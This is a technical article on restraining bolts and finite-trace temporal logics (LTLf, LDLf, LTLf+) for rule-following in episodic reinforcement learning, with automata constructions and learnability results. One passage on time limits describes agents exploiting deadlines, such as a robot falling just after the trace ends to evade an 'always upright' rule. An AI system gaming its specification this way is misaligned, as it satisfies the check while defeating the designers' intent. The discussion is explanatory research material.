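# Finite-trace temporal logic and restraining bolts in episodic reinforcement learning

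## Episodes, rewards and goals that depend on history

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial which actions bring in the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, under rules set by the task's designer. This works well when a single moment shows whether the agent has done something good, such as winning a game or getting out of a maze. But many ordinary instructions, such as "Enter the archive only after you have permission" and "give every guest exactly one drink", concern the order or number of events over time, so judging whether the agent has followed them requires knowing what happened earlier.

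A restraining bolt is an add-on that teaches a reinforcement learning agent to follow rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events unfold over time. It monitors features of the world that the agent does not perceive and checks them against the rules. It gives the agent extra reward when events satisfy a rule, and also signals how far each rule has progressed. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea and took the name from Star Wars, where a restraining bolt is a small cylinder that owners attach to a droid to limit its actions to the ones they want (*Restraining Bolt*, in the films' official databank). Unlike the fictional device, which restricts the droid directly, the reinforcement learning version changes only the agent's rewards and observations, and its inventors do not guarantee that the trained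 agent will obey. This raises the question of whether such a constraint is simply more reward or something separate from reward.

### Decision processes, returns and episodes

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that gives the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. At each time step, the agent observes the state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state.

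A decision process is Markov if the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018) treats this condition as a restriction on the state more than on the process. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. Whether a task is Markov therefore depends partly on what the designer chose to include in the state.

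A policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually a function from states to actions or to probabilities over actions. The measure of how well a run went is the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, serves two purposes according to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours rewards that come soon. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to finish sooner. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. An MDP with discounting always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Many learning algorithms therefore search only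 among policies that ignore the past.

Many tasks end, and one run from a starting state to a terminal state is called an episode. The world then resets, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one went. Episodes usually vary in length. Because the sum of rewards in an episode is finite, the designer may set γ to 1 and add the rewards up. Rules about counting, such as "exactly one drink", can be checked against the final count when the episode ends.

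In reinforcement learning the agent starts with the states and actions but without the transition and reward functions. A model-based method estimates those functions first and then plans with them. A model-free method skips that step and learns from experience directly. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, keeps a table in which the entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it moves one entry a little towards what has just happened:

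Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is a small step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. The update uses s, a, r and s′, but no earlier history. If the robot's sensors give the same readings in two situations at a party, the table has one row for both.

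### The party robot

De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. Its state consists of its own position and orientation and the locations of the items and people. It can move, grasp an item and deliver it, and it earns a reward for every completed delivery. It cannot tell one person from another or look up anyone's age, and it has no memory of who has received what. With this state and reward, the robot learns the shortest way to bring one item to any person, but the hosts want each person to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol.

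Suppose the rule about drinks applies to a single guest and the staff keep the bar stocked, so that nothing in the robot's surroundings shows whether it has already delivered a drink. In one case, the robot stands at the guest's table with a drink in its gripper, and the guest has had nothing all evening. In the other, everything is the same except that the guest finished a drink ten minutes ago. The state s, the action "deliver" and the next state s′ are identical in both cases, so the function R(s, a, s′) must give the same number for both.

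No choice of that number works. If it is positive, a second delivery also adds to the return, so the best policy is to keep delivering drinks until the episode ends. If it is zero or negative, the robot has no incentive to serve even one. Ending the episode at the first delivery would fix this simple case, but not one where the robot must also bring a snack or serve a second guest.

If a host counts the drinks and gives the robot a reward of +1 for the first and −1 for each one after that, the rewards are correct. But the robot's state is the same each time, so a policy that maps states to actions still prescribes the same behaviour. The same action in the same state earns +1 on some occasions and −1 on others, and nothing the robot can observe explains the difference. A bolt therefore sends a progress signal along with its rewards. De Giacomo and colleagues note that without this signal,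 the agent could not act differently at different stages of a rule.

Goals that depend on history are common. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, mention a robot that should bring coffee each time someone asks for it, and one that should enter restricted areas only after getting permission. The rewards for such behaviour are non-Markovian, meaning that they depend on the history and not only on the latest state and action. Murphy thinks reward functions will in general have to be of this kind, and gives an example from the video game Minecraft, where a single state or transition may not show whether a player has sheared a sheep to obtain wool.

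All of this is compatible with what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. The hypothesis does not limit what the signal may depend on, so the host who counts drinks is computing a valid one. The problem is the narrower habit of computing the reward only from the latest step of whatever state the agent happens to have.

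The usual remedy is to add the missing history to the state. Brafman and colleagues point out that once the state records that somebody has asked for coffee, a reward for bringing coffee in such a state is Markovian again and rewards the same behaviour as before. The difficulty is choosing what to record. A complete log of the evening would be enough, but then hardly any state would recur, and tabular Q-learning would have almost no repeated visits to average over. The designer needs the smallest record that still determines whether the rule is satisfied.

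The ban on alcohol for minors fails for another reason, which is that the robot cannot perceive the guest's age or the contents of the glass. If its state included both, an ordinary reward on the latest step could penalise the offence. No memory is needed, because one delivery is enough to break the ban, whatever happened earlier. *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020) uses this ban on its own as its opening example. At the party, the robot therefore lacks both memory and perception, and extending its state with a log of its own observations would supply only the memory.

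### Fluents, traces and a three-state automaton

Rules about the party are written in terms of fluents, which are true-or-false features of the world, such as "a drink is served at this step". A labelling function takes the state of the world and returns the set of fluents that are true in it. A trace is the sequence of these sets, one for each step of an episode or part of one. The trace ends when the episode ends, and the next episode starts a new one, so a drink served at yesterday's party does not count against today's.

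In the bolt framework, the agent's state and the fluents derive from the same world. As the world passes through the situations w₁, …, wₙ, the agent's sensors produce the states s₁, …, sₙ and the bolt's sensors produce the trace ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ. No one has to specify how the two sequences relate. For the party robot, the trace depends on each person's identity, age and the items they have received, and De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that a commercial face-analysis service could supply such information. Their mathematics assumes that the labels are correct, although a system that estimates ages from faces can get them wrong. *Noisy Restraining Bolt* (2021) relaxes this assumption, using binary classifiers to estimate from noisy observations which fluents are present.

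A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads a trace one step at a time and either accepts or rejects it. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state and some of which are accepting. Its transition function gives the next automaton state from the current one and the set of fluents true at the present step. The DFA accepts the trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends, and rejects it otherwise.

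The automaton for "exactly one drink" reads a single fluent, *served*, which is true at the steps where the guest receives a drink. It has three states:

- "None" is the start state. The automaton stays there while *served* is false and moves to "one" when *served* is true.
- "One" is the only accepting state. The automaton stays there while *served* is false and moves to "two or more" when *served* is true.
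- "Two or more" has no exit. Whatever the later steps contain, the automaton stays there.

If an evening has four steps and the robot serves the guest only at the second, the automaton starts in "none", stays there after the first step, moves to "one" at the second and remains there to the end, so it accepts. If an evening has three steps and the robot serves a drink at the first and another at the third, the automaton moves to "one" at the first step, stays there at the second and moves to "two or more" at the third, so it rejects.

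The rejected trace would have been accepted if the party had ended one step earlier, when the automaton was in its accepting state, "one". In that state the robot has kept the rule so far, but a later step can still break it. Once the automaton reaches "two or more", rejection is permanent. An evening without any drinks is also rejected, because the automaton is still in "none" at the end, but one delivery would have satisfied the rule.

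These three states supply the information missing from the robot's own state. They omit the time of each delivery and the length of the evening, and keep only what can still affect whether the trace is accepted. The automaton needs all three. "One" has to be separate from the other two because it is the only state that accepts a trace ending now. "None" and "two or more" both reject such a trace, but they have to be separate because delivering one more drink leads to acceptance from "none" and not from "two or more".

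This automaton is small enough to draw by hand, but the full rule for drinks and snacks needs a larger one. With two guests there are four items to deliver, each either delivered or outstanding, which makes 16 combinations. Adding one failure state for any surplus gives 17 automaton states. With ten guests there are 2²⁰ + 1 states, or more than a million. De Giacomo and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to find such states by hand outside very simple cases. For their bolts, a person instead writes a formula, which can fit in a line or two, and a mechanical procedure builds the automaton from it.

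## Linear temporal logic on finite traces, and why it suits tasks that end

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs, adds operators about time, such as "next" and "eventually", to "and", "or" and "not". Its standard form describes infinite traces. LTLf evaluates the same formulas on finite traces, such as the record of one evening at the party.

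### Syntax and truth conditions

Suppose a trace has steps 1 to n. A formula is true or false at each step, and it is true of the whole trace if it is true at step 1. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, build all formulas from the following parts:

- A fluent *a* is true at step i if the trace contains *a* at that step.
- ¬φ ("not φ") is true at step i if φ is false there, and φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") is true if both parts are.
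- ○φ ("next φ") is true at step i if i < n and φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j between i and n, and φ is true at every step from i up to but excluding j.

The other operators are abbreviations:

- ◇φ ("eventually φ") stands for *true* U φ. It is true at step i if φ is true at i or at some later step of the trace.
- □φ ("always φ") stands for ¬◇¬φ. It is true at step i if φ is true at every step from i to n.
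- *last* stands for ¬○*true*. It is true only at step n, because no step follows.
- ●φ ("weak next φ") stands for ¬○¬φ. It is true at step i if i = n or if φ is true at step i + 1.

The ordinary, or strong, next operator ○ and the weak next operator ● differ only at the last step of a trace, where ○φ is false and ●φ is true for every φ. An infinite trace has no last step, so the two operators coincide in standard LTL.

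In terms of the fluent *served*, the rule "exactly one drink" becomes

◇*served* ∧ □(*served* → ●□¬*served*)

The left half requires a delivery at some step, and the right half requires that no delivery follow another. On the four-step evening with a single delivery at step 2, ◇*served* is true. The implication holds trivially at steps 1, 3 and 4, where the guest gets nothing. It also holds at step 2, because □¬*served* is true at step 3, so the formula is true of the trace. The formula is false on the three-step evening with deliveries at steps 1 and 3, because the implication fails at step 1. It is also false on an evening without drinks, because ◇*served* fails. The three-state automaton likewise accepts the first trace and rejects the other two.

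Suppose a three-step evening has its only delivery at step 3. The guest has had exactly one drink, and the automaton finishes in its accepting state. The formula is also true, because ●□¬*served* is automatically true at the last step. With ○ in place of ●, the formula would be false, because it would require a fourth step without a delivery and there is no fourth step. The version with the strong next means "exactly one drink, and not at the last step", and a designer who tested it only on evenings with an early delivery would not notice the difference.

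A strong next is harmless in some positions. For example, the right half of the rule is equivalent to ¬◇(*served* ∧ ○◇*served*), which rules out a second delivery. The strong next is inside a negation here, and the negation turns it into a weak next.

### How meanings shift on finite traces

Let *docked* be true when the robot is at its charging station. On an infinite trace, □◇*docked* means that the robot returns to the station infinitely often, and ◇□*docked* means that from some step on it stays there forever. On a finite trace, both formulas mean only that the robot is at the station at the last step, n. If □◇*docked* is true, then ◇*docked* is true at step n, and since no later step exists, *docked* must be true at step n itself. If ◇□*docked* is true, the robot stays docked from some step through step n. Conversely, if the robot is docked at step n, both formulas are true.

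De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting "eventually" and "always" directly inside one another is never meaningful in LTLf. On infinite traces, alternating them produces different meanings up to three levels deep. A designer who wants the robot to recharge regularly therefore cannot use the standard LTL formula □◇*docked*, because a robot that docks only once, at closing time, satisfies it in LTLf. Nesting them through another connective still works, as in □(*requested* → ◇*served*), which means on both kinds of trace that every request is met by a delivery at the same step or later.

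A set of rules can even be consistent on infinite traces and contradictory on finite ones. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, give the formula

◇*a* ∧ □(*a* → ◇*b*) ∧ □(*b* → ◇*a*) ∧ □(¬*a* ∨ ¬*b*)

If *a* means "the robot delivers a drink" and *b* means "the robot delivers a snack", the robot must deliver at least one drink, follow each drink with a snack and each snack with a drink, and never deliver both at one step. It can do this by alternating forever if the party never ends, but not if the party ends, because the last delivery would need another after it.

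The example also shows that a shortcut in earlier software can give the wrong automaton. The usual automaton for LTL is a Büchi automaton, which reads an infinite trace and accepts it if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Some planning researchers proposed building this automaton and then treating it as an ordinary finite automaton with the same accepting states. For the formula above, the correct finite automaton accepts nothing, but the Büchi automaton has accepting states that a finite trace can reach, so the shortcut wrongly accepts some finite traces.

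### Padding a finite trace

Another way to reuse tools for infinite traces is to pad the finite trace into an infinite one. The designer adds a proposition *end*, which becomes true after the last step of the finite trace and stays true forever, while every other proposition is false. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali call an LTLf formula insensitive to infiniteness if every finite trace satisfies it exactly when the padded trace satisfies it under standard LTL semantics.

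For a fluent *p*, the formula ◇*p* passes because padding adds no step at which *p* is true. The formula □*p* fails because padding sets *p* to false at every added step, which is also why a prohibition such as □¬*p* passes.

| Formula | On an infinite trace | On a finite trace | Same value after padding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇*p* | *p* at some step | *p* at some step | Yes |
| □*p* | *p* at every step, forever | *p* at every step until the end | No |
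| □¬*p* | *p* at no step | *p* at no step | Yes |
| □◇*p* | *p* infinitely often | *p* at the last step | No |
| ◇□*p* | *p* forever from some step on | *p* at the last step | No |
| □(*q* → ◇*p*) | *p* at or after every *q* | *p* at or after every *q* | Yes |

The general test uses a translation f that confines each operator to the steps before *end*. For example, it turns ◇φ into ◇(f(φ) ∧ ¬*end*) and □φ into □(f(φ) ∨ *end*). A formula φ is insensitive to infiniteness if and only if φ and f(φ) are equivalent on every infinite trace in the padded form. Checking this equivalence is a standard LTL problem, so existing software can do it.

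De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali ran the test on the 18 standard patterns of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes, and 17 passed. These include "*a* happens at least once", "*a* happens at most once", "*b* follows every *a*" and "*b* happens only after *a*". The pattern that failed is meant to prevent task *b* from coming immediately after task *a*. Its usual formula, □(*a* ≡ ○¬*b*), contains a strong next, so on a finite trace it also forbids *a* as the last task. Replacing the strong next with a weak one fixes this. Except for "always", the constraints of PDDL 3.0, a standard language for planning problems, also pass if their goal conditions require at least one fluent to be true.

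The rule "exactly one drink" is the conjunction of "at least once" and "at most once". Both pass, and combining passing formulas with "and" and "not" always gives another passing formula, so the rule passes too. The faulty version with the strong next fails because, if the only delivery comes at the last real step, it is false on the finite trace but true once padding adds a following step. Someone who checked this version with a tool for infinite traces would therefore see correct verdicts even though the formula is wrong.

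### The case for finite traces in episodic tasks

The argument that LTLf suits episodic reinforcement learning has three premises:

1. Every episode ends, and so produces a finite trace.
2. Every LTLf formula is either true or false of any finite trace.
3. For every LTLf formula there is a DFA that accepts exactly the traces of which the formula is true.

A monitor can therefore read the trace as it unfolds, store only the current automaton state, and determine at the end of the episode whether the agent has followed the rule.

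The truth conditions refer only to steps 1 to n, so a formula's truth value is settled once the trace ends. An observer who watches an infinite trace for a finite time cannot always determine the truth value. However long *p* has failed to occur, ◇*p* may still come true, and however long *p* has held, □*p* may still fail.

Finite automata are also easier to work with in practice than Büchi automata. Whether a Büchi automaton accepts depends on which states recur forever, which an observer cannot determine at any given moment. Many applications also need a deterministic automaton, and converting a Büchi automaton into one is notoriously difficult. In *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) blame this conversion for holding back reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that meet a specification whatever their environment does. Finite automata have determinisation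 algorithms that work well in practice, and tools for LTLf synthesis have reached an unprecedented scale. The resulting DFA can still be very large in the worst case.

The remaining premise, that episodes end, is true by definition, but it leaves open why an episode ends and whether the ending is part of the task.

### Time limits

Many training environments stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. If □*p* ("always *p*") holds on a trace, it also holds on every prefix of that trace, so stopping early can only hide a violation. For ◇*p* ("eventually *p*"), the only error it can cause is a failure that a longer episode would have avoided, as when a guest counts as unserved because the drink would have arrived one step later. "Exactly one drink" combines both kinds of requirement, so a cut-off can cause a failure by coming before the first drink or hide a violation by coming before a second.

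Whether this is an error depends on what the limit is for. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish tasks with a real deadline from tasks where the limit is used only for training, in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. If the party closes at midnight, the verdict at midnight is the right one, but the agent needs to know how much time is left. In their simplest example, an agent in state A can stay, for no reward, or jump to state B, for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 at every step. The best policy is to wait in A and jump at the last step. An agent that cannot observe the time cannot learn this policy, and the best it can do is never jump.

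In another of their tasks, the agent drives a car in a slow queue and receives a reward only for reaching an exit, which amounts to "eventually *arrived*" with a deadline. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of advancing the car. Overtaking has an 80% chance but carries a 10% risk of a collision that ends the episode. An agent that observed the remaining time learned to choose between the two actions according to the time and distance left, while agents that did not observe it settled on various fixed mixtures of the two. A simulated one-legged robot with access to the time learned to leap forward and fall just before the end, which gained it some extra distance. A robot under the rule □*upright* could similarly exploit the deadline by losing its balance just late enough to hit the floor after the trace has ended.

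When a task with a restraining bolt has a deadline, the agent again lacks information it needs. The automaton for "exactly one drink" does not count steps, so the agent cannot tell from its own state and the automaton's state how close the end is. Fetching a drink from a distant table may be worthwhile with 50 steps left but is pointless with two. The remaining time therefore has to be added to the state, as the number of drinks was.

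If the time limit only serves training, a verdict at the cut-off treats an interrupted trace as complete. Pardo and colleagues advise against treating such a cut-off as a real ending and recommend that the learner add its own estimate of the return it would have collected had the episode continued. The one-legged robot learned to hop for at least a million steps when trained this way on 200-step episodes. With an LTLf rule, the learner would similarly postpone the verdict and estimate the future return from both the agent's state and the automaton state. But the designer must then specify where the real trace ends, and some tasks have traces that never end.

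A robot that patrols a building has no natural last step. Its owner can divide the work into shifts and apply an LTLf rule to each one. This is reasonable for "visit the archive once per shift", but it distorts obligations that cross a boundary. If someone makes a request just before a shift ends and the robot fulfils it just after, the robot has broken □(*requested* → ◇*served*) on that shift. LTLf also cannot express properties such as "keep returning to every floor forever", because its traces are finite.

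### Which temporal goals an agent can learn with a guarantee

Finite traces also affect what an agent can learn. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) study when an agent can have a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee for maximising the probability of satisfying an LTL formula in an unknown environment. This guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy comes within ε of the highest achievable probability. The number of samples may grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent does not know them.

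They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a number H such that the first H steps of any trace determine whether the formula is true. "*p* now and at the next step" is finitary, while ◇*p* and □*p* are not.

The reason is visible in a pair of tiny environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. One action leads to a good state h with probability p, the other leads to a bad state q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The environments differ only in which action is which. An agent that always picks the right action satisfies ◇h with certainty, however small p is, because it can keep trying. But until it has left g at least once, it has no evidence about which environment it is in. For any ε below one half, a guarantee that covers both environments requires at least

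N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.1, this comes to 161 samples for p = 0.01, 1,609 for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. No fixed number is enough for every p. The same pair of environments rules out a guarantee for □¬q, "never reach the bad state". When Yang and colleagues ran published algorithms on the example with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples they needed rose steeply as p fell.

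LTLf, whose traces are all finite, avoids this problem if the designer fixes a maximum episode length H in advance. The first H steps then determine whether each formula is satisfied, and known algorithms for finite-horizon rewards provide the guarantee. With a known limit, events too rare for the agent to discover are also too rare to matter much. If H = 100 and p = 0.000001, even the right action reaches h in only about one episode in 10,000, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. If p = 0.01, the right action succeeds in 63% of episodes, so a mistake matters much more, but the agent needs only a few hundred samples to learn which action is right.

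Without a limit on episode length, the lower bound on N also applies to LTLf. Suppose an episode ends as soon as the agent reaches h or q. Every episode then ends with probability 1, every trace is finite, and ◇h is an ordinary LTLf formula, but the bound is the same as before. An episode lasts 1/p steps on average, so a bound on the average length would give the agent information about p, which it is not supposed to have. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) classes LTLf goals among reachability goals, which ask the agent to reach one of a set of target states. PAC learning is impossible for these goals when the transition probabilities are wholly unknown. LTLf therefore suits episodes well enough to decide whether an agent has followed a rule, but guaranteeing that the agent will learn to follow it requires a further assumption about the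 length of episodes or about the environment.

"Always" rules face the same difficulty. Alur, Bansal and colleagues, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications, which require that something bad never happens. They trace this to a lack of robustness, meaning that a slightly inaccurate model can lead to a completely wrong policy. In one of their examples, an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities changes the best policy, and the new best policy satisfies the rule with probability 0 in the original environment.

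### Replies to the impossibility result

One reply is to change the objective by discounting. In 2021 Yang and colleagues listed restraining bolts among the LTL-like objectives whose learnability was still open. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, then proved that an objective is learnable if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for any tolerance there is a number H such that traces with the same first H steps receive scores within that tolerance of each other. Discounted rewards meet this condition. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, for example, everything after step 917 adds at most 0.01 to the return. The proof covers discounted reward machines, which are finite automata that output rewards as they read a trace. A bolt with discounting has essentially the same structure, so the result should extend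 to it, although the paper does not include bolts among its three applications.

However, the policy that maximises a discounted reward may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose that one action reaches the goal at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise never, while another is certain to reach it after 20 steps. The slow action is better under the formula ◇*goal*, since it satisfies the formula with probability 1 rather than 0.9. But with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, its expected return is only 0.82, against 0.9 for the fast action, so the agent learns to take the fast one. Raising γ fixes this case, but the problem returns if the delay is long enough. Alur, Bansal and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, preserves the best policies for reachability under all transition probabilities.

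Other replies keep the formula and assume more about the environment. PAC algorithms for reachability exist if the agent knows the smallest non-zero transition probability. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) covers all of LTL, with a sample bound that depends on the ε-recurrence time, roughly how long a finite run must last before it resembles the long-term behaviour of an infinite one. In the two-state example, such assumptions exclude very small values of p. They are useful to someone who knows the environment well, but the theorem still holds for agents without such knowledge.

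Palasamudram and colleagues instead weaken what the agent must achieve in finite time. Their algorithm works in stages. At stage k it assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, sets both ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ, and learns as if the assumption were right. If the smallest probability is 0.001, the assumption is correct from stage 10 onwards. Eventually ε falls below the gap between the best policies and the next best, after which any policy within ε of the optimum is exactly optimal. The failure probabilities of the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some finite stage the algorithm outputs only optimal policies. This is stronger than the guarantee in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024), which according to Palasamudram and colleagues still allows infinitely many non-optimal policies. But the stage after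 which every policy is optimal depends on the unknown environment, so a user who stops training cannot tell whether the algorithm has reached it.

### Infinite traces built from finite ones

For tasks that never end, Aminof and colleagues extend LTLf to a logic called LTLf+. It describes an infinite trace through its prefixes, the finite traces formed by its first step, its first two steps, and so on. Any LTLf formula φ can follow one of four quantifiers:

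- ∀φ means that every prefix satisfies φ.
- ∃φ means that at least one prefix does.
- ∀∃φ means that infinitely many prefixes do.
- ∃∀φ means that all but finitely many prefixes do.

Formulas of these kinds can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". Let φ be ◇(*last* ∧ *docked*), which is true of a prefix that ends with the robot at its station. Then ∀∃φ means that the robot is at its station infinitely often, and ∃∀φ means that from some step on it never leaves. Finite traces cannot express this distinction.

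If φ is the formula for "exactly one drink", the right specification is ∃∀φ, which requires every prefix from some point on to satisfy φ and so is true only if the robot never serves a second drink. The weaker ∃φ is true as soon as the guest has received a first drink, even if the robot serves a second one later.

A companion logic, PPLTL+, builds on pure-past LTL (PPLTL), whose temporal operators refer only to the current and earlier steps. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) explains that LTLf evaluates a formula at the start of a finite trace, while PPLTL evaluates it at the end. In PPLTL, "exactly one drink" is written O *served* ∧ ¬O(*served* ∧ Y O *served*), where O means "at this or an earlier step" and Y means "at the previous step".

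LTLf+, PPLTL+ and standard LTL can express exactly the same properties of infinite traces. LTLf+ and PPLTL+ have an advantage only in synthesis, where software can avoid determinising Büchi automata. It turns each finite-trace formula into a DFA, runs the DFAs in parallel, and needs conditions about infinite repetition only to combine their results. Checking satisfiability, however, is harder in the worst case for LTLf+ than for LTL.

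In *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025), De Giacomo, Li and colleagues apply both logics to Markov decision processes. They combine the DFAs into a Büchi automaton with limited nondeterminism, pair it with the decision process and compute a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Their method assumes known transition probabilities, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to it. The theorem would still apply to an agent that had to learn to achieve the same goals by trial and error, because every LTLf+ formula is equivalent to some LTL formula and most of the interesting ones are not finitary.

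## Linear dynamic logic and the translation into automata

LTLf can express rules that count drinks up to any fixed number, such as "exactly one" or "at most three", but it cannot express "the robot serves an even number of drinks". A DFA can check this rule with two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", changes state at every delivery, and accepts if it finishes in "even". Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which De Giacomo and Vardi introduced in 2013, adds regular expressions to LTLf and can express every rule that a DFA can check.

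### The limits of LTLf

LTLf has the same expressive power as first-order logic over finite traces, where variables stand for steps and formulas can express the order of steps and which fluents are true at them. For example, "exactly one drink is delivered" becomes "there is a step x with a delivery, and no other step has one". Star-free regular expressions also have the same expressive power. They combine patterns by union, concatenation and complement but lack the operator * for unlimited repetition.

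LTLf formulas cannot express parity, such as whether the robot delivers an even number of drinks in an evening. If the robot delivers a drink at every step, then for each LTLf formula there is some evening length beyond which one more delivery never changes the truth value. For "at most three deliveries" that length is four, since the formula is false from then on. The truth value of "an even number of deliveries" changes with every further delivery, however long the evening is.

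Monadic second-order logic removes the limit by adding variables for sets of steps. For example, a nonzero number of deliveries is even exactly when some set contains the first delivery and every second one after it, but not the last. This logic has the same expressive power as regular expressions, and therefore as DFAs. It still cannot express "as many drinks as snacks" unless the party has a maximum length, because checking that rule otherwise requires an unlimited counter, which no DFA has.

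A designer could write regular expressions directly, but these have no operators for "not" or "and". If complement is added, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed to decide whether any trace matches an expression, even a star-free one. LDLf instead places regular expressions inside the operators of a logic that has "not" and "and".

### Path expressions and formulas

Papers on LDLf differ in how they treat the end of a trace. The definition here follows De Giacomo and Favorito (2021), in *Compositional Approach to Translate LTLf/LDLf into Deterministic Finite Automata*. A trace with steps 1 to n has positions 1 to n + 1. Position i lies just before step i, and position n + 1 lies after the last step. A path expression ρ leads from one position to another:

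- A condition χ on the fluents, such as ¬*served*, leads from i to i + 1 if step i exists and satisfies χ.
- A test ψ? leads from i to i itself if the formula ψ is true there.
- A sequence ρ₁; ρ₂ follows ρ₁ and then ρ₂.
- A choice ρ₁ + ρ₂ follows either one.
- A repetition ρ* follows ρ any number of times, including zero.

Formulas combine these expressions with "not" and "and". The formula *tt* is true at every position and *ff* at none. The two new operators are:

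- ⟨ρ⟩φ is true at i if ρ leads from i to at least one position where φ is true.
- [ρ]φ is true at i if φ is true at every position to which ρ leads from i. It is automatically true if ρ leads nowhere.

The abbreviation *end* stands for [*true*]*ff*. It is true only at position n + 1, because from any earlier position the condition *true* leads one step forward, to a position where *ff* is false. The rule about an even number of drinks is then

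⟨((¬*served*)\*; *served*; (¬*served*)\*; *served*)\*; (¬*served*)\*⟩*end*

Each round of the outer repetition covers two deliveries and any steps before or between them. The last part covers the steps after the final delivery, and *end* requires the path to cover the whole trace.

The formula is true on the three-step evening with deliveries at steps 1 and 3. One round of the outer repetition covers the delivery at step 1, the empty step 2 and the delivery at step 3, and so reaches position 4, where *end* is true. The formula is false on the four-step evening with its only delivery at step 2. The outer repetition cannot complete a round, and the last part can cover step 1 but not step 2, so the path reaches only positions 1 and 2, where *end* is false.

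Whether a formula is true on a trace can depend on whether the convention allows a position after the last step. De Giacomo and Vardi's 2013 paper allows no such position and translates a regular expression ρ as ⟨ρ⟩*last*. A path that stops at the last step has not yet checked the fluents there. With *last* in place of *end*, the formula above would be false on the evening with deliveries at steps 1 and 3, because the path would have to stop before checking for the second delivery. Their later paper, *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, avoids this problem by assuming that every trace finishes with an extra marker step. A designer who copies a formula from one paper into a tool built on another should test it on traces where something happens at the last step.

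Every LTLf formula can be translated into an LDLf formula of proportional length. A fluent *a* becomes ⟨*a*⟩*tt*, "next φ" becomes ⟨*true*⟩(φ ∧ ¬*end*), and "φ until ψ" becomes ⟨(φ?; *true*)\*⟩(ψ ∧ ¬*end*). The condition ¬*end* is needed because negated fluents are true at position n + 1, where there is no step. Without it, "eventually no drink" would be true of every evening, even one with a delivery at each step.

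### The cost of reasoning

A formula is satisfiable if some trace makes it true. A designer might check satisfiability to find out whether a set of rules contradicts itself. The problem is PSPACE-complete for both LTLf and LDLf, which means that an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the length of the formula, although it may take exponential time. LTLf is already this hard because it can encode classical planning problems, so LDLf's additional expressive power does not raise the worst-case complexity.

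*Computational methods for Dynamic Answer Set Programming* (2025) notes, however, that the original procedure for LDLf produces circular definitions for some formulas, such as those with a repetition inside a repetition, as in (χ\*)\*. The inner repetition may cover no steps, so the rule for the outer one can refer back to itself without moving forward. Smith (2021), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, replaced the regular expressions with small automata, and satisfiability for the resulting logic is still in PSPACE. The formula for an even number of drinks does not cause the problem, because every round of each repetition covers at least one step.

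### From "exactly one drink" to three states

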